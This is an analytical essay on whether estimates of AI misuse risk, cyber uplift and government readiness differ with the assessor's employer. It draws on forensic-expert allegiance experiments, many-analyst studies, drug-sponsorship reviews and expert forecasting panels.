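# Do AI risk estimates depend on who makes them?

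## What does it mean for a risk estimate to tilt with its author's position?

Criminals used AI against 84% of the ransomware victims in a 2026 survey, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of a dark-web fraud forum, counted more than 1,000 events in the stages where fraudsters carry out a scheme and take the money, and 8 of them involved AI.

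These figures cannot describe the same thing, because Semperis, which sells protection against such attacks, asked victims, while the forum researchers read what criminals write to one another. Gaps of this size are common in estimates of AI risk. People often attribute them to the estimator's position, as when a firm that sells security reports a large threat and a scholar known for doubting such firms reports a small one. This explanation is plausible but hard to check. Whether it is right matters because the officials and executives who use these numbers to set rules and budgets can seldom redo the measurement themselves.

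Three quantities are in dispute. *Misuse risk* is the chance and size of harm from people deliberately using AI to cause it, which excludes accidents and systems that act against their operators' wishes. *Government readiness* is how well public bodies could prevent, detect and respond to harm from AI. *Cyber uplift* is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the tools available without it, and it depends heavily on the baseline chosen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that counts help only if it goes "beyond other publicly available research or tools". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from an attacker who makes negligible or no use of AI. If the publicly available tools include last year's free chatbots, a new model can correctly be found to give little uplift over those tools and a great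 deal over no AI.

An assessor's *institutional position* is who employs or funds the assessor, and what that employer or funder stands to gain or lose from the estimate. Estimates *tilt* when they consistently differ from the true value in a direction that can be predicted from the assessor's institutional position. If a vendor guesses too high one year and too low the next, its estimates are wrong but don't tilt. Tilt doesn't require dishonesty, because people can share their colleagues' bias for years without noticing.

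### The four groups

Much of the public evidence about attacks on computer systems comes from security vendors, which sell software and services to protect those systems. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of how malware operators control infected machines, names surveys and vendors' telemetry (data that installed software sends back) as the traditional sources. One vendor, Sophos (2026), reports on a customer base of over 625,000 organisations.

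AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models and answer to customers, investors and regulators for how people use them. Several now publish accounts of criminals abusing their products. Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, defends the practice in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* but also calls it marketing, because the accounts show that the company caught the abuse, stopped it and can regulate itself.

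Government bodies have to defend their budgets and past performance, even though they have no product to sell. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns of attacks and advises organisations on how to withstand them, so when it reports on the threat, it is also partly reporting on how well its own advice works.

Academic critics are researchers, mostly at universities, who test what the other groups claim. They get their money from salaries and grants and their standing from publication. For example, in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched underground forums and found no major disruption of criminal hacking up to mid-2026.

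Some institutions belong to two groups. Google develops the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for clients and whose findings Google publishes in *M-Trends 2026* (2026). A frightening estimate of AI-driven attacks could bring Mandiant more work but also lead to regulation of Gemini. University papers can also have authors who work for vendors. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) was a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and two of its four authors worked for the vendor Safe Security. MIT later withdrew the paper, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported.

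### How position could reach the estimate

The most obvious cause of tilt is an *incentive effect*, in which what the assessor's institution stands to gain or lose influences the estimate. *Command & Control* notes that vendors' statistics have often drawn scrutiny for over-reporting, which raises the perceived risk and may help sales. An incentive effect doesn't require anyone to invent anything. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), on the economics of using AI to find software flaws, observes that most published campaigns come from well-resourced organisations with strong reasons to report success. Failed campaigns and floods of false alarms are rarely published, so even if every published result were correct, their average would overstate what the tools can do.

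*Selection* can produce the same pattern without pressure from any employer. Someone who expects AI to make every petty criminal more capable has a reason to join a threat-intelligence team, while someone who thinks that idea is overblown has a reason to stay in a criminology department. Average opinion will then differ between the two workplaces even though nobody changed their mind to suit an employer. Taking assessors off the company payroll would therefore remove an incentive effect but not a selection effect.

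Then there is access to data. Only the companies that run the models see what users ask of them, and Forrester argues that the public would otherwise lack the evidence of early attempts at autonomous attacks. Other assessors look at other slices of the world:

- Mandiant draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025, so it sees the break-ins that people brought in specialists to investigate.
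- Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals, all at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families*. Organisations that repelled every attack are not in the sample.
- Hughes and colleagues read forums that anyone can join, which tells them little about invitation-only groups or larger criminal organisations.

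Each may describe its own slice faithfully. The trouble starts when a reader takes the slice for the whole.

The last route is the choice of what to count. In Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65% of victims said that AI had made the attack more effective. Proofpoint is a security vendor with much the same commercial interest as Semperis, yet its figure is lower than the 84% who reported any use of AI. Both figures can be right, because attackers can use AI without gaining much from it. Vendors also label attacks differently. *Command & Control* found that what one vendor calls a "targeted attack", another often calls a traditional one. A choice of definition becomes an incentive effect when the assessor picks it for the number it yields, which is hard for outsiders to distinguish from an honest choice.

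Only some of these routes lead to error. Suppose a developer's estimate of misuse is higher than a forum researcher's because the developer has read its own logs. The difference goes with institutional position, but the developer's estimate is closer to the truth. A similar argument has gone on for years over whether vendors inflate cybercrime figures to sell software. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that charge along with the reply that hardly anyone else knows the field well enough to run the surveys. The reply is plausible, but Hughes and colleagues point out that vendors and developers generally do not release the data behind their reports, so accepting it requires a good deal of trust.

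### Which way each group should lean

A claim about tilt is only testable if the direction comes before the evidence. The interests described above suggest these directions:

| Group | Misuse risk and cyber uplift | Government readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security vendors | High: a larger threat sells more protection | Low: unprepared agencies are potential customers |
| AI developers | Low, to avoid regulation; or high, to advertise capability or win rules that burden rivals | No clear direction |
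| Government bodies | High: a larger threat supports a larger budget | High: readiness is their own record |
| Academic critics | Low: deflating a claim earns reputation | Low: official assurances are claims too |

Vendors are predicted to publish alarming estimates because they have something to sell, so a restrained estimate from a vendor is evidence against the prediction. Sophos writes that evidence of entirely novel attack types "remains limited rather than absent", which counts a little against it. If we added that restraint also helps vendors sell, both alarming and calm estimates would fit the prediction, and we could no longer use it to predict what vendors will publish.

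The usual account of developers' incentives fits any risk estimate they could publish, so it can't predict whether their estimates will be high or low. Developers might give low estimates for the same reason any company might understate the hazards of its product. Hughes and colleagues give a reason to expect high ones. They use the term "criti-hype" for warnings that inflate a technology's apparent power, and argue that it attracts investment and encourages regulation that only large, established companies can meet. Both explanations are reasonable, but to test the account, one has to specify beforehand which incentive should be stronger and when. One testable version is that developers rate the danger of AI in general, or of future models, higher than independent assessors do, and rate the model they are about to release lower.

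Government bodies are a different case because their two predictions concern different quantities, so an agency can hold both that the threat is growing and that its response is sound. The NCSC came close to saying both in November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), published by a news outlet that the vendor Recorded Future owns, reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that existing best practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This fits the prediction, but an accurate agency would say the same if those things were true, so the statement alone cannot settle whether the agency tilts.

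If academic critics are identified by their doubts about AI risk, their low estimates follow from the definition and are not evidence of how working at a university affects estimates. A fair comparison has to select researchers by employer, and that changes the prediction, because academics can build a reputation by demonstrating an alarming risk as well as by debunking one. Hughes and colleagues note that the largest body of academic work with data on criminal use of AI consists of laboratory studies, in which security researchers get around a model's safeguards and test what it can do.

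### Four kinds of claim

It helps to check that groups are making the same kind of claim before comparing them. Much of the apparent disagreement about AI and crime comes from comparing claims of four different kinds.

*Measured capability* is what a model does in a test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites evidence that models' chance of success on a cyber range, a simulated network for practice attacks, rises log-linearly with their general capability (a straight line when one axis is logarithmic). It finds the evidence on biological uplift more ambiguous. Frontier models score about 52% on one virology test, against about 22% for experts. But answering questions is different from helping a novice through laboratory work, and the paper also records a judgement that biological uplift is "modest".

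*Observed misuse* is what people are known to have done with AI. It can lag far behind capability. Hughes and colleagues give the example of Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts data by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells. Researchers can make it work, but ordinary criminals rarely use it. The lag can last for years or end quickly, so a count of past cases is weak evidence about misuse next year.

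*Forecast harm* combines the other two with assumptions about the future. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the average expected harm with AI by the average expected harm without it, so a result of 2 would mean that AI doubles the risk. The inputs are estimates from human experts and from language models that simulate experts. Current AI raised the estimated risk in nearly all of the paper's attack scenarios. The largest increase was in a phishing scenario, where attackers send deceptive messages to get information or access. These results are judgements about harm that nobody has yet measured.

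*General attitude* is how worried someone is about AI as a whole. Its best-known measure is "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe or human extinction. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks the people who build or fund the systems, but warns that definitions of doom and time horizons vary between estimates. Differences between their estimates and other people's therefore may not show tilt.

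One person could believe, without contradiction, that models are highly capable, that criminals have made little use of them so far, that serious harm is likely within three years, and that society will cope. If four institutions each published one of those views, they would seem to disagree.

### What would count as evidence of tilt

The problem can be put as a small piece of algebra. Write an estimate as $y = \theta + t + e$, where $\theta$ is the true value of whatever the assessor set out to estimate, $t$ is the tilt of the assessor's group and $e$ is random error. The gap between a vendor's estimate and a critic's is then

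$$y_V - y_C = (\theta_V - \theta_C) + (t_V - t_C) + (e_V - e_C)$$

The term $\theta_V - \theta_C$ is the part of the gap that arises because the two groups answered different questions. It could be nearly all of the gap between the 84% of ransomware victims and the 8 forum events in 1,000. Asking both groups the same question removes this term. Larger samples shrink the random errors, which are the only errors a confidence interval reflects. The remaining gap is a difference in tilt, some of which may arise because one group has information that the other lacks. Giving both groups the same evidence removes that part and leaves the tilt due to incentives, selection and differences of judgement.

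Even then the comparison cannot show who is wrong. Suppose that a vendor puts the share of attacks involving AI at 40% and a university team puts it at 10%, using the same definition and files. The gap is 30 points whether the true share is 10% and the vendor is wrong, or 40% and the university team is wrong. We can tell which estimate is right only from a known outcome, such as a later forensic count or a forecast whose date has passed. Known outcomes are the scarcest of these kinds of evidence, and for the largest harms there may never be a usable one.

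## What have other fields found about the assessor's side and the answer?

An experiment can show whether an assessor's side affects an estimate even when nobody knows the true value. Researchers randomly assign assessors to opposing sides and give them all the same question and evidence. Random assignment spreads prior opinions evenly between the sides, so if the answers differ by more than chance would produce, the side caused the difference. Nobody can randomly assign people to careers at a security vendor or an AI developer, but courts offer a close alternative because lawyers hire outside experts one case at a time.

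### Experts hired by one side

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists often advise American courts on how dangerous an offender is. In 23 sexual-violence trials in Texas, prosecution experts gave higher scores on the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits, than defence experts did. Short (2024), in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, reports a large gap of 1.03 standard deviations. But lawyers look for experts who will help their case, so selection alone could explain the gap. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, argue that only a true experiment can distinguish this selection from a change in experts' opinions after they are hired.

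They had published such an experiment in 2013 with two colleagues, Guarnera and Rufino. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the method. The team offered practising experts free training in two risk-assessment instruments if they would later score offenders' files for what looked like a real legal consultation. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 returned three weeks later. An attorney told half of them that he represented the prosecution and the other half that he represented the defence. He talked for 15 minutes. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, as defence counsel he might remark that "not every sex offender really poses a high risk of reoffending", and he hinted at more paid work. Each expert earned $400. They all scored the same real cases, and only four guessed that the consultation was fake.

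On each of the three main cases, the prosecution's experts scored the offender about three points higher on the PCL-R, where a score of 30 or more is the usual danger zone. Psychologists often express such a gap as an effect size,

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_P - \bar{x}_D}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}_P$ and $\bar{x}_D$ are the average scores from the prosecution's and the defence's experts and $s$ is the standard deviation among experts on the same side. Short gives $d$ as 0.55 to 0.85 for the PCL-R. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would then outscore a randomly chosen defence expert 65% to 73% of the time, against 50% if the side made no difference. For the second instrument, the Static-99R, $d$ ran from 0.14 to 0.42 and the differences were not statistically significant. (Short counts 99 experts rather than 108, and Murrie and Boccaccini themselves say 100.)

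In 29% of possible pairings, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher than the defence's expert did. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce a gap that large in under 3% of pairings. This comparison probably overstates the effect of being hired by one side. A three-point average gap and an effect size near 0.7 imply a standard deviation of about four points among experts on the same side. With that much ordinary disagreement, roughly one pairing in six would show a six-point gap in the prosecution's favour even if side had no effect. So perhaps half of the large gaps were due to random error and the rest to side.

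The PCL-R leaves more to the scorer's judgment than the Static-99R does. Clinicians using the PCL-R rate traits such as lack of remorse, and two careful readers of the same file can disagree about them. The Static-99R is actuarial, meaning it adds up recorded facts such as age and previous offences. An expert who leans towards the prosecution can resolve a dozen doubtful PCL-R ratings upwards without noticing, but has little room to change a count of convictions.

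Evaluators regain some discretion after scoring the Static-99R, because they have to explain to the court what the score means. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, a survey of evaluators, found that defence evaluators preferred to report five-year reoffending rates and to compare the offender with routine samples, which makes the risk look lower. Prosecution evaluators preferred ten-year rates and high-risk comparison groups. Defence evaluators were also more likely to favour reporting confidence intervals, since these convey uncertainty. The survey didn't assign evaluators to sides, so some of these differences may come from which evaluators end up working for each side.

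The 2013 experiment doesn't show why the experts' judgments shifted toward their side. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) lists three possible causes: a feeling of belonging to a team, attention to whatever supports the side's case, and dependence on the side's money. The fake attorney in the experiment introduced all three at once. Only the third is clearly an incentive effect, and an assessor with no financial stake could still show the other two. Experts also judged their own vulnerability to bias poorly. When Murrie asked them who was most vulnerable, those in the public sector named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones.

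The experiment also cannot show which side was wrong, because it had no neutral group. Short describes a study that tried to address this problem. Adams and Jung collected 261 Canadian sentencing decisions in sexual assault cases and compared the experts' Static-99R assessments with their own. Prosecution experts tended to give higher scores than the researchers, and defence experts lower ones, but there were too few defence experts to support a conclusion about them.

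### Selection, and attempts to repeat the result

Random assignment removes selection from an experiment, but selection still occurs in real courtrooms. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whom they would work for in death-penalty cases. About 68% would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court, 20% would refuse all three, and 9% would work for the defence but never for the prosecution. This last group opposed the death penalty most strongly, averaging 2.0 on a nine-point scale of support, against 3.3 for those who would work for anyone. None of the respondents would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence.

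Prior opinion therefore affects which side people end up on, and being on that side then affects the scores they give. The Texas gap of 1.03 is wider than the experimental gaps, as one would expect if the two effects add up. The comparison is loose, though, because real experts also spend far longer with their lawyers and may see different material.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Short gave 82 participants a police interrogation to read, either alone or with material from one side's lawyers and expert. Those who saw the extra material leaned towards the side it came from. A second experiment, with 38 participants, found that explaining an expert witness's duty to the court didn't reduce this tendency. Two other studies that Otzipka and Volbert review used the same case and the same hiring letters. Sauerland and colleagues found the effect, but Arbiyah and colleagues did not.

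Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment falls in between. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge a child's allegation of abuse on behalf of the defence, the court or the accessory prosecution, a German role in which a lawyer represents the victim. On a scale from 0 to 100, the allegation's credibility averaged about 20 among participants working for the defence and about 27 among those working for the victim, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060 across the three groups). The two groups also listed different evidence as most important to their judgment, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.047). Both results are so close to the threshold that neither is clear evidence for or against an effect. The study had fewer participants than planned. It also paid them in vouchers worth a few euros and drew more than half of them from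 current students, so it tested a weaker form of allegiance than the 2013 experiment did.

The strength of the evidence also seems to matter. Short reports an experiment by McAuliff and Arter in which 25 expert witnesses evaluated a police interview with a child. The experts favoured whoever had hired them mainly when the interview was not blatantly flawed. They had less room to disagree when the interviewer had obviously planted the answers.

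### Learning one's side before or after reading

The forensic experts knew who had hired them before they read the files. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) tested whether that order matters. It is part of a series of experiments in which people are randomly assigned the role of plaintiff or defendant, read identical materials about a lawsuit, predict what a judge who read the same materials awarded, and then try to negotiate a settlement. In an earlier experiment in the series, about a motor accident, each side's predictions were biased in its own favour, and the larger the bias, the more likely the pair was to fail to settle.

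In the 1995 experiment, pairs who knew their roles while reading the facts deadlocked more often than pairs who learned their roles only afterwards. Both groups knew their roles by the time they bargained and had the same reason to want a good settlement, so wanting to win can't fully explain the difference. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that people who know their role interpret the facts in its favour as they read, and so form different ideas of what is fair.

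Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got results largely in line with the original. Legal training doesn't seem to prevent self-serving judgments of fairness. Stark and Milyavsky summarise earlier research as showing that lawyers and law students, on average, make them when they represent a client.

An analyst at a security vendor or an AI developer is like the people who knew their role from the start. Analysts learn who pays them long before they see the incident reports, so a sincere effort to be fair when they write the estimate may come too late.

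### The same data and a free choice of method

Researchers who estimate AI risk usually design their own method, which gives them far more discretion than court experts, who fill in a form that somebody else designed. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke studied this kind of discretion in a large experiment, reported in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They gave teams of social scientists the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams found effects ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. The researchers' prior beliefs barely predicted their results, and more than 95% of the variation remained unexplained even after the organisers had coded every decision they could identify.

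Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed results from 71 of the teams (158 researchers and 1,253 statistical models) and reached a different conclusion. Before the teams began their analysis, each researcher had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Teams that favoured immigration estimated that it had more positive effects on support for social programmes than teams that opposed it did. After adjustment for team size, experience and academic discipline, the gap was large enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of all estimates to the 63rd.

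They trace 68% of that gap to combinations of five decisions:

- whether to merge attitudes to different programmes, such as jobs and health, into one score
- whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as yearly arrivals
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 round of the survey

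A reviewer could defend either choice on each of these decisions. No single decision mattered much, but certain combinations did. Only anti-immigration teams used certain combinations that gave strongly negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most positive results. Other participants graded each team's planned method without seeing its results and gave moderate teams the highest marks on average.

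Borjas and Breznau argue that the original analysis missed this pattern because it controlled for the teams' modelling choices. Suppose that every pro-immigration team picks model A, which yields positive estimates, and every anti-immigration team picks model B, which yields negative ones. Comparing only teams that used the same model would show no effect of opinion, even though opinion determined the results. An analyst of AI risk estimates could make the same mistake by comparing vendors with academics only where they share a definition of "AI-driven attack", which would miss any bias caused by the choice of definition.

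This logic is sound, but the finding may be unreliable. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers and showed that the result depends heavily on the adjustment for discipline. That adjustment compares teams with similar academic backgrounds, so a team whose background is unique in the data drops out of the estimate. Four teams dropped out, along with 80 estimates that ran against the hypothesis. With those teams back in, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a commentary on the dispute, Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 models and found a significant effect in three (the published model and two similar ones).

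Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. Their original paper had also tried many models and found an effect in 88% of the 883, though by a looser standard of significance. Each pair of authors chose which models counted as reasonable alternatives, and each pair's choice favoured its own conclusion.

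The critics have the stronger case for now. Before any adjustment, the two camps' average estimates are close together (0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams), and a gap that grows once an analyst adds controls needs a good explanation. Borjas and Breznau have a reason to adjust for discipline, since training shapes both political views and methods, but that doesn't explain why the gap is so much smaller without the adjustment. Also, only nine teams opposed immigration, and the researchers' opinions weren't randomly assigned. In a comment under the commentary, a reader adds that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for welfare, so they would welcome a negative estimate.

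Nobody disputes that the answers varied widely. Competent teams given the same dataset and question disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative, mostly for reasons that have no known connection to their opinions. Two AI risk estimates can therefore be far apart even if neither assessor's opinions biased the result.

### Sponsors and drug trials

Medicine has the longest record of comparing results by who paid for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. It combined evidence from 75 papers, each of which compared drug or device studies by source of funding. Studies that the manufacturer sponsored were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked. If 50 of every 100 independent studies were favourable, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones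 would be.

Sponsored studies also reached more favourable overall conclusions, but their conclusions agreed with their results only 0.83 times as often as in other studies (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98), though only six papers had examined this agreement. So part of the sponsor's advantage comes from how the results are described.

Lundh and colleagues found that reviewers' standard checks for bad method, the usual explanation for a biased trial, could not account for the difference. These checks include whether the trial assigned patients to treatments at random and whether it hid from them which treatment they were getting. A sponsor can also influence how a study frames its question, how it is designed and run, how the data are analysed, which results are published, and what "spin" the conclusions are given (Medical Xpress, 2017). For example, a company could test its new drug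 against too low a dose of an old one. The trial could pass every check and still make the new drug look better than it is.

None of this proves that money changes results, because companies choose what to fund. A firm that pays for large trials only when early evidence looks good will report more successes than a university that tests treatments unlikely to work, even if each of the firm's results is accurate. The ratio also shows only how often results were favourable, not how much they were inflated. According to *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, a summary by the family doctors' organisation WONCA, 19 papers reported the size of effects, but in ways too different for the reviewers to pool.

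A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, compares only trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably inflated, since doctors are more likely to cite a trial that found a treatment works. The difference between them is harder to explain this way, but it may arise because companies prefer to be the only funder of trials of their most promising products.

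### How far this applies to AI risk

The forensic and courtroom experiments establish cause because they randomly assigned participants to sides. They make it reasonable to suspect that working for a vendor, a developer or an agency can change an honest person's estimate. The immigration and drug studies cannot establish cause, but they identify points where bias could enter, and AI risk assessment has many of them. Before anyone measures cyber uplift, somebody has to choose the baseline, the type of attacker and the threshold for counting an attack as successful. Security firms also choose which threats to write about, much as drug companies choose which trials to publish.

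If bias enters through judgement calls, groups should disagree more on questions that require more judgement. For example, vendors and academics should roughly agree on how many malware samples in a shared collection contain calls to a language model, but differ more on how many attacks AI "enabled". An equal gap on both questions would suggest another cause, such as access to different data.

The size of the effect doesn't transfer to AI risk estimates. The effect size of 0.7 on the PCL-R comes from American clinicians who scored a few files after a short conversation with a lawyer. Years of exposure to an employer's view could make the effect larger for a vendor's analyst, while colleagues who check the work and customers who notice false alarms could make it smaller. The direction of the effect is also less certain, because an AI developer's employee may not know whether the company would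 prefer a high estimate or a low one, whereas the forensic experts knew which answer would please whoever had hired them.

These fields differ most from AI risk assessment in what assessors can check their answers against. In the forensic, courtroom and immigration experiments, everyone worked from the same files or dataset. The courtroom predictions could be compared with a judge's award, an offender's later record can show whether a risk score was too high, and independent researchers can repeat a drug trial. AI vendors, developers and agencies mostly work from their own private records, and many of the harms they estimate have not happened. McAuliff and Arter's experts stopped favouring their side when the evidence was plainly bad, but an analyst estimating the chance of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid within five years seldom has evidence that clear in either direction.

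## Do experts answer differently by employer when all are asked the same question?

The most careful survey to put the same questions about AI to people with different employers is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. It found that people who work for AI companies make much the same forecasts as economists, computer scientists and policy researchers. Another survey found a wide gap, but it was between people who work on AI safety and everyone else.

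### Whom LEAP asked, and what

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three monthly waves of a survey. Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they invited highly cited AI researchers, leading economists, people who had helped build major models or worked at well-funded AI companies, and research staff at policy institutes such as RAND and Brookings. At least one survey was completed by 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. They were grouped by current employer, so a professor who had moved to an AI company counted as industry. Twenty of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The survey also included 60 superforecasters (generalists whose forecasts were highly accurate in past tournaments)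 and 1,400 members of the US public.

Each question has a date and a written rule for settling the answer. For example, panellists forecast the highest score that any AI model will have reached on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. They see past figures before they answer, and on many questions they give a low, a middle and a high estimate. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can also win prizes for accuracy, under scoring rules that give them the best expected result when they report what they believe. An employee who skewed a forecast to suit an employer would therefore expect to lose money, but only a little.

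Murphy and colleagues took the 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress, and compared each of the six pairs of expert groups on every forecast, making 408 comparisons. Only 32 of them (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. At the 5% threshold they used, chance alone would produce about 20. The surplus of 12 is hard to interpret because the comparisons aren't independent. The same person gives several percentiles and several dates for one question, so one group with unusual answers can produce many of the significant differences.

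The groups are small, which Murphy and colleagues warn makes real differences harder to detect. Even so, the 60 superforecasters differed significantly from the experts on about 31% of the same forecasts, usually by predicting less progress, and the public differed on 91%. An employer gap as large as the superforecaster gap would probably have shown up more often than it did. So the panel's forecasts don't support the common beliefs that economists are sceptical of AI progress and that AI company staff are bullish about it.

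Uneven participation is a bigger worry. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its effort into AI safety, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the sample to correct both imbalances and saw no meaningful change in the overall results. That offers limited reassurance, because reweighting moves an average very little. If people with ties to effective altruism gave forecasts 10 points higher than everyone else's, cutting their share from 28% to 12% would lower the average by 1.6 points. Reweighting also can't correct for the absence of lab staff who declined if their views differ from those of colleagues who accepted.

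The 68 forecasts in LEAP's comparison cover topics such as benchmark scores, driverless taxis, investment, electricity and drug discovery. None measures misuse risk, cyber uplift or government readiness. The panel has no group for security vendors, and its policy experts come mostly from think tanks, so its null result applies to AI developers and academics but provides little evidence about vendors or officials. LEAP also gives everyone the same definition, baseline and deadline, so it can't detect bias that comes from choosing them differently.

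### Company leaders and their employees

The heads of AI companies forecast much faster progress than the panel does. Murphy and colleagues quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk gave a roughly 100% chance that AI will exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and expected human-level AI in perhaps five to ten years.

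LEAP described a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. It then asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that this scenario fitted best. The average expert answered 23%. This is a forecast of other panellists' opinions, not a 23% chance that the scenario comes true. A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising its report after an error over this kind of framing. On any reading, the gap between the leaders and the panel is wide, because most panellists reject the leaders' dates.

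The 76 industry employees did not lean toward company leaders' forecasts, which suggests that working for an AI company is not enough to produce such forecasts. The gap may arise because a chief executive chooses the subject and wording, speaks in public and is raising money, while an engineer at the same firm answers someone else's question. Murphy and colleagues also quote panellists' reasoning without naming them. Selection could also explain the gap, since people who expect enormous progress soon are the most likely to found a company to build it. Access to data could too, since leaders see models before anyone outside does. The gap does not show that the leaders are wrong. In an earlier tournament that the same institute ran, experts and superforecasters both underestimated how far AI would get by 2025.

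### Forecasts of harm in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from the ninth wave of LEAP, which ran in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Fewer named people deliberately using AI as a weapon, which means that much of the 62% is not misuse risk.

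The survey asked for some forecasts twice, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The median expert's answers were:

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
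| The same, in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| The same, in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Two experts who agree on how dangerous rapid AI progress would be can therefore publish risk estimates that differ several times over, because only one of them expects rapid progress. The cybercrime forecasts depend less on how fast AI progresses. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and experts expect them to rise by about $25 billion by 2031 even if progress is slow, and by another $24 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion is the closest thing in the survey to an estimate of cyber uplift, but it includes only losses that AI better than today's would add and that victims would report to one American agency.

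The institute's summary compares experts with superforecasters and the public, and for cybercrime it gives only the experts' forecasts, but it doesn't divide the experts by employer. LEAP's finding that experts' answers hardly differ by employer therefore rests on questions about progress. It may not hold for questions about harm, where employers have more at stake.

These waves show that a forecast of harm reveals little about someone's general attitude to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in wave 8, a month earlier, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, against 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. Superforecasters were thus the most hopeful about AI as a whole even though they gave the highest probability of a major harm event,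 while the public was the least hopeful and gave the lowest probability. The panel also forecast large benefits. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the tenth wave, reports that forecasts for a world of rapid progress included a 10-year increase in life expectancy.

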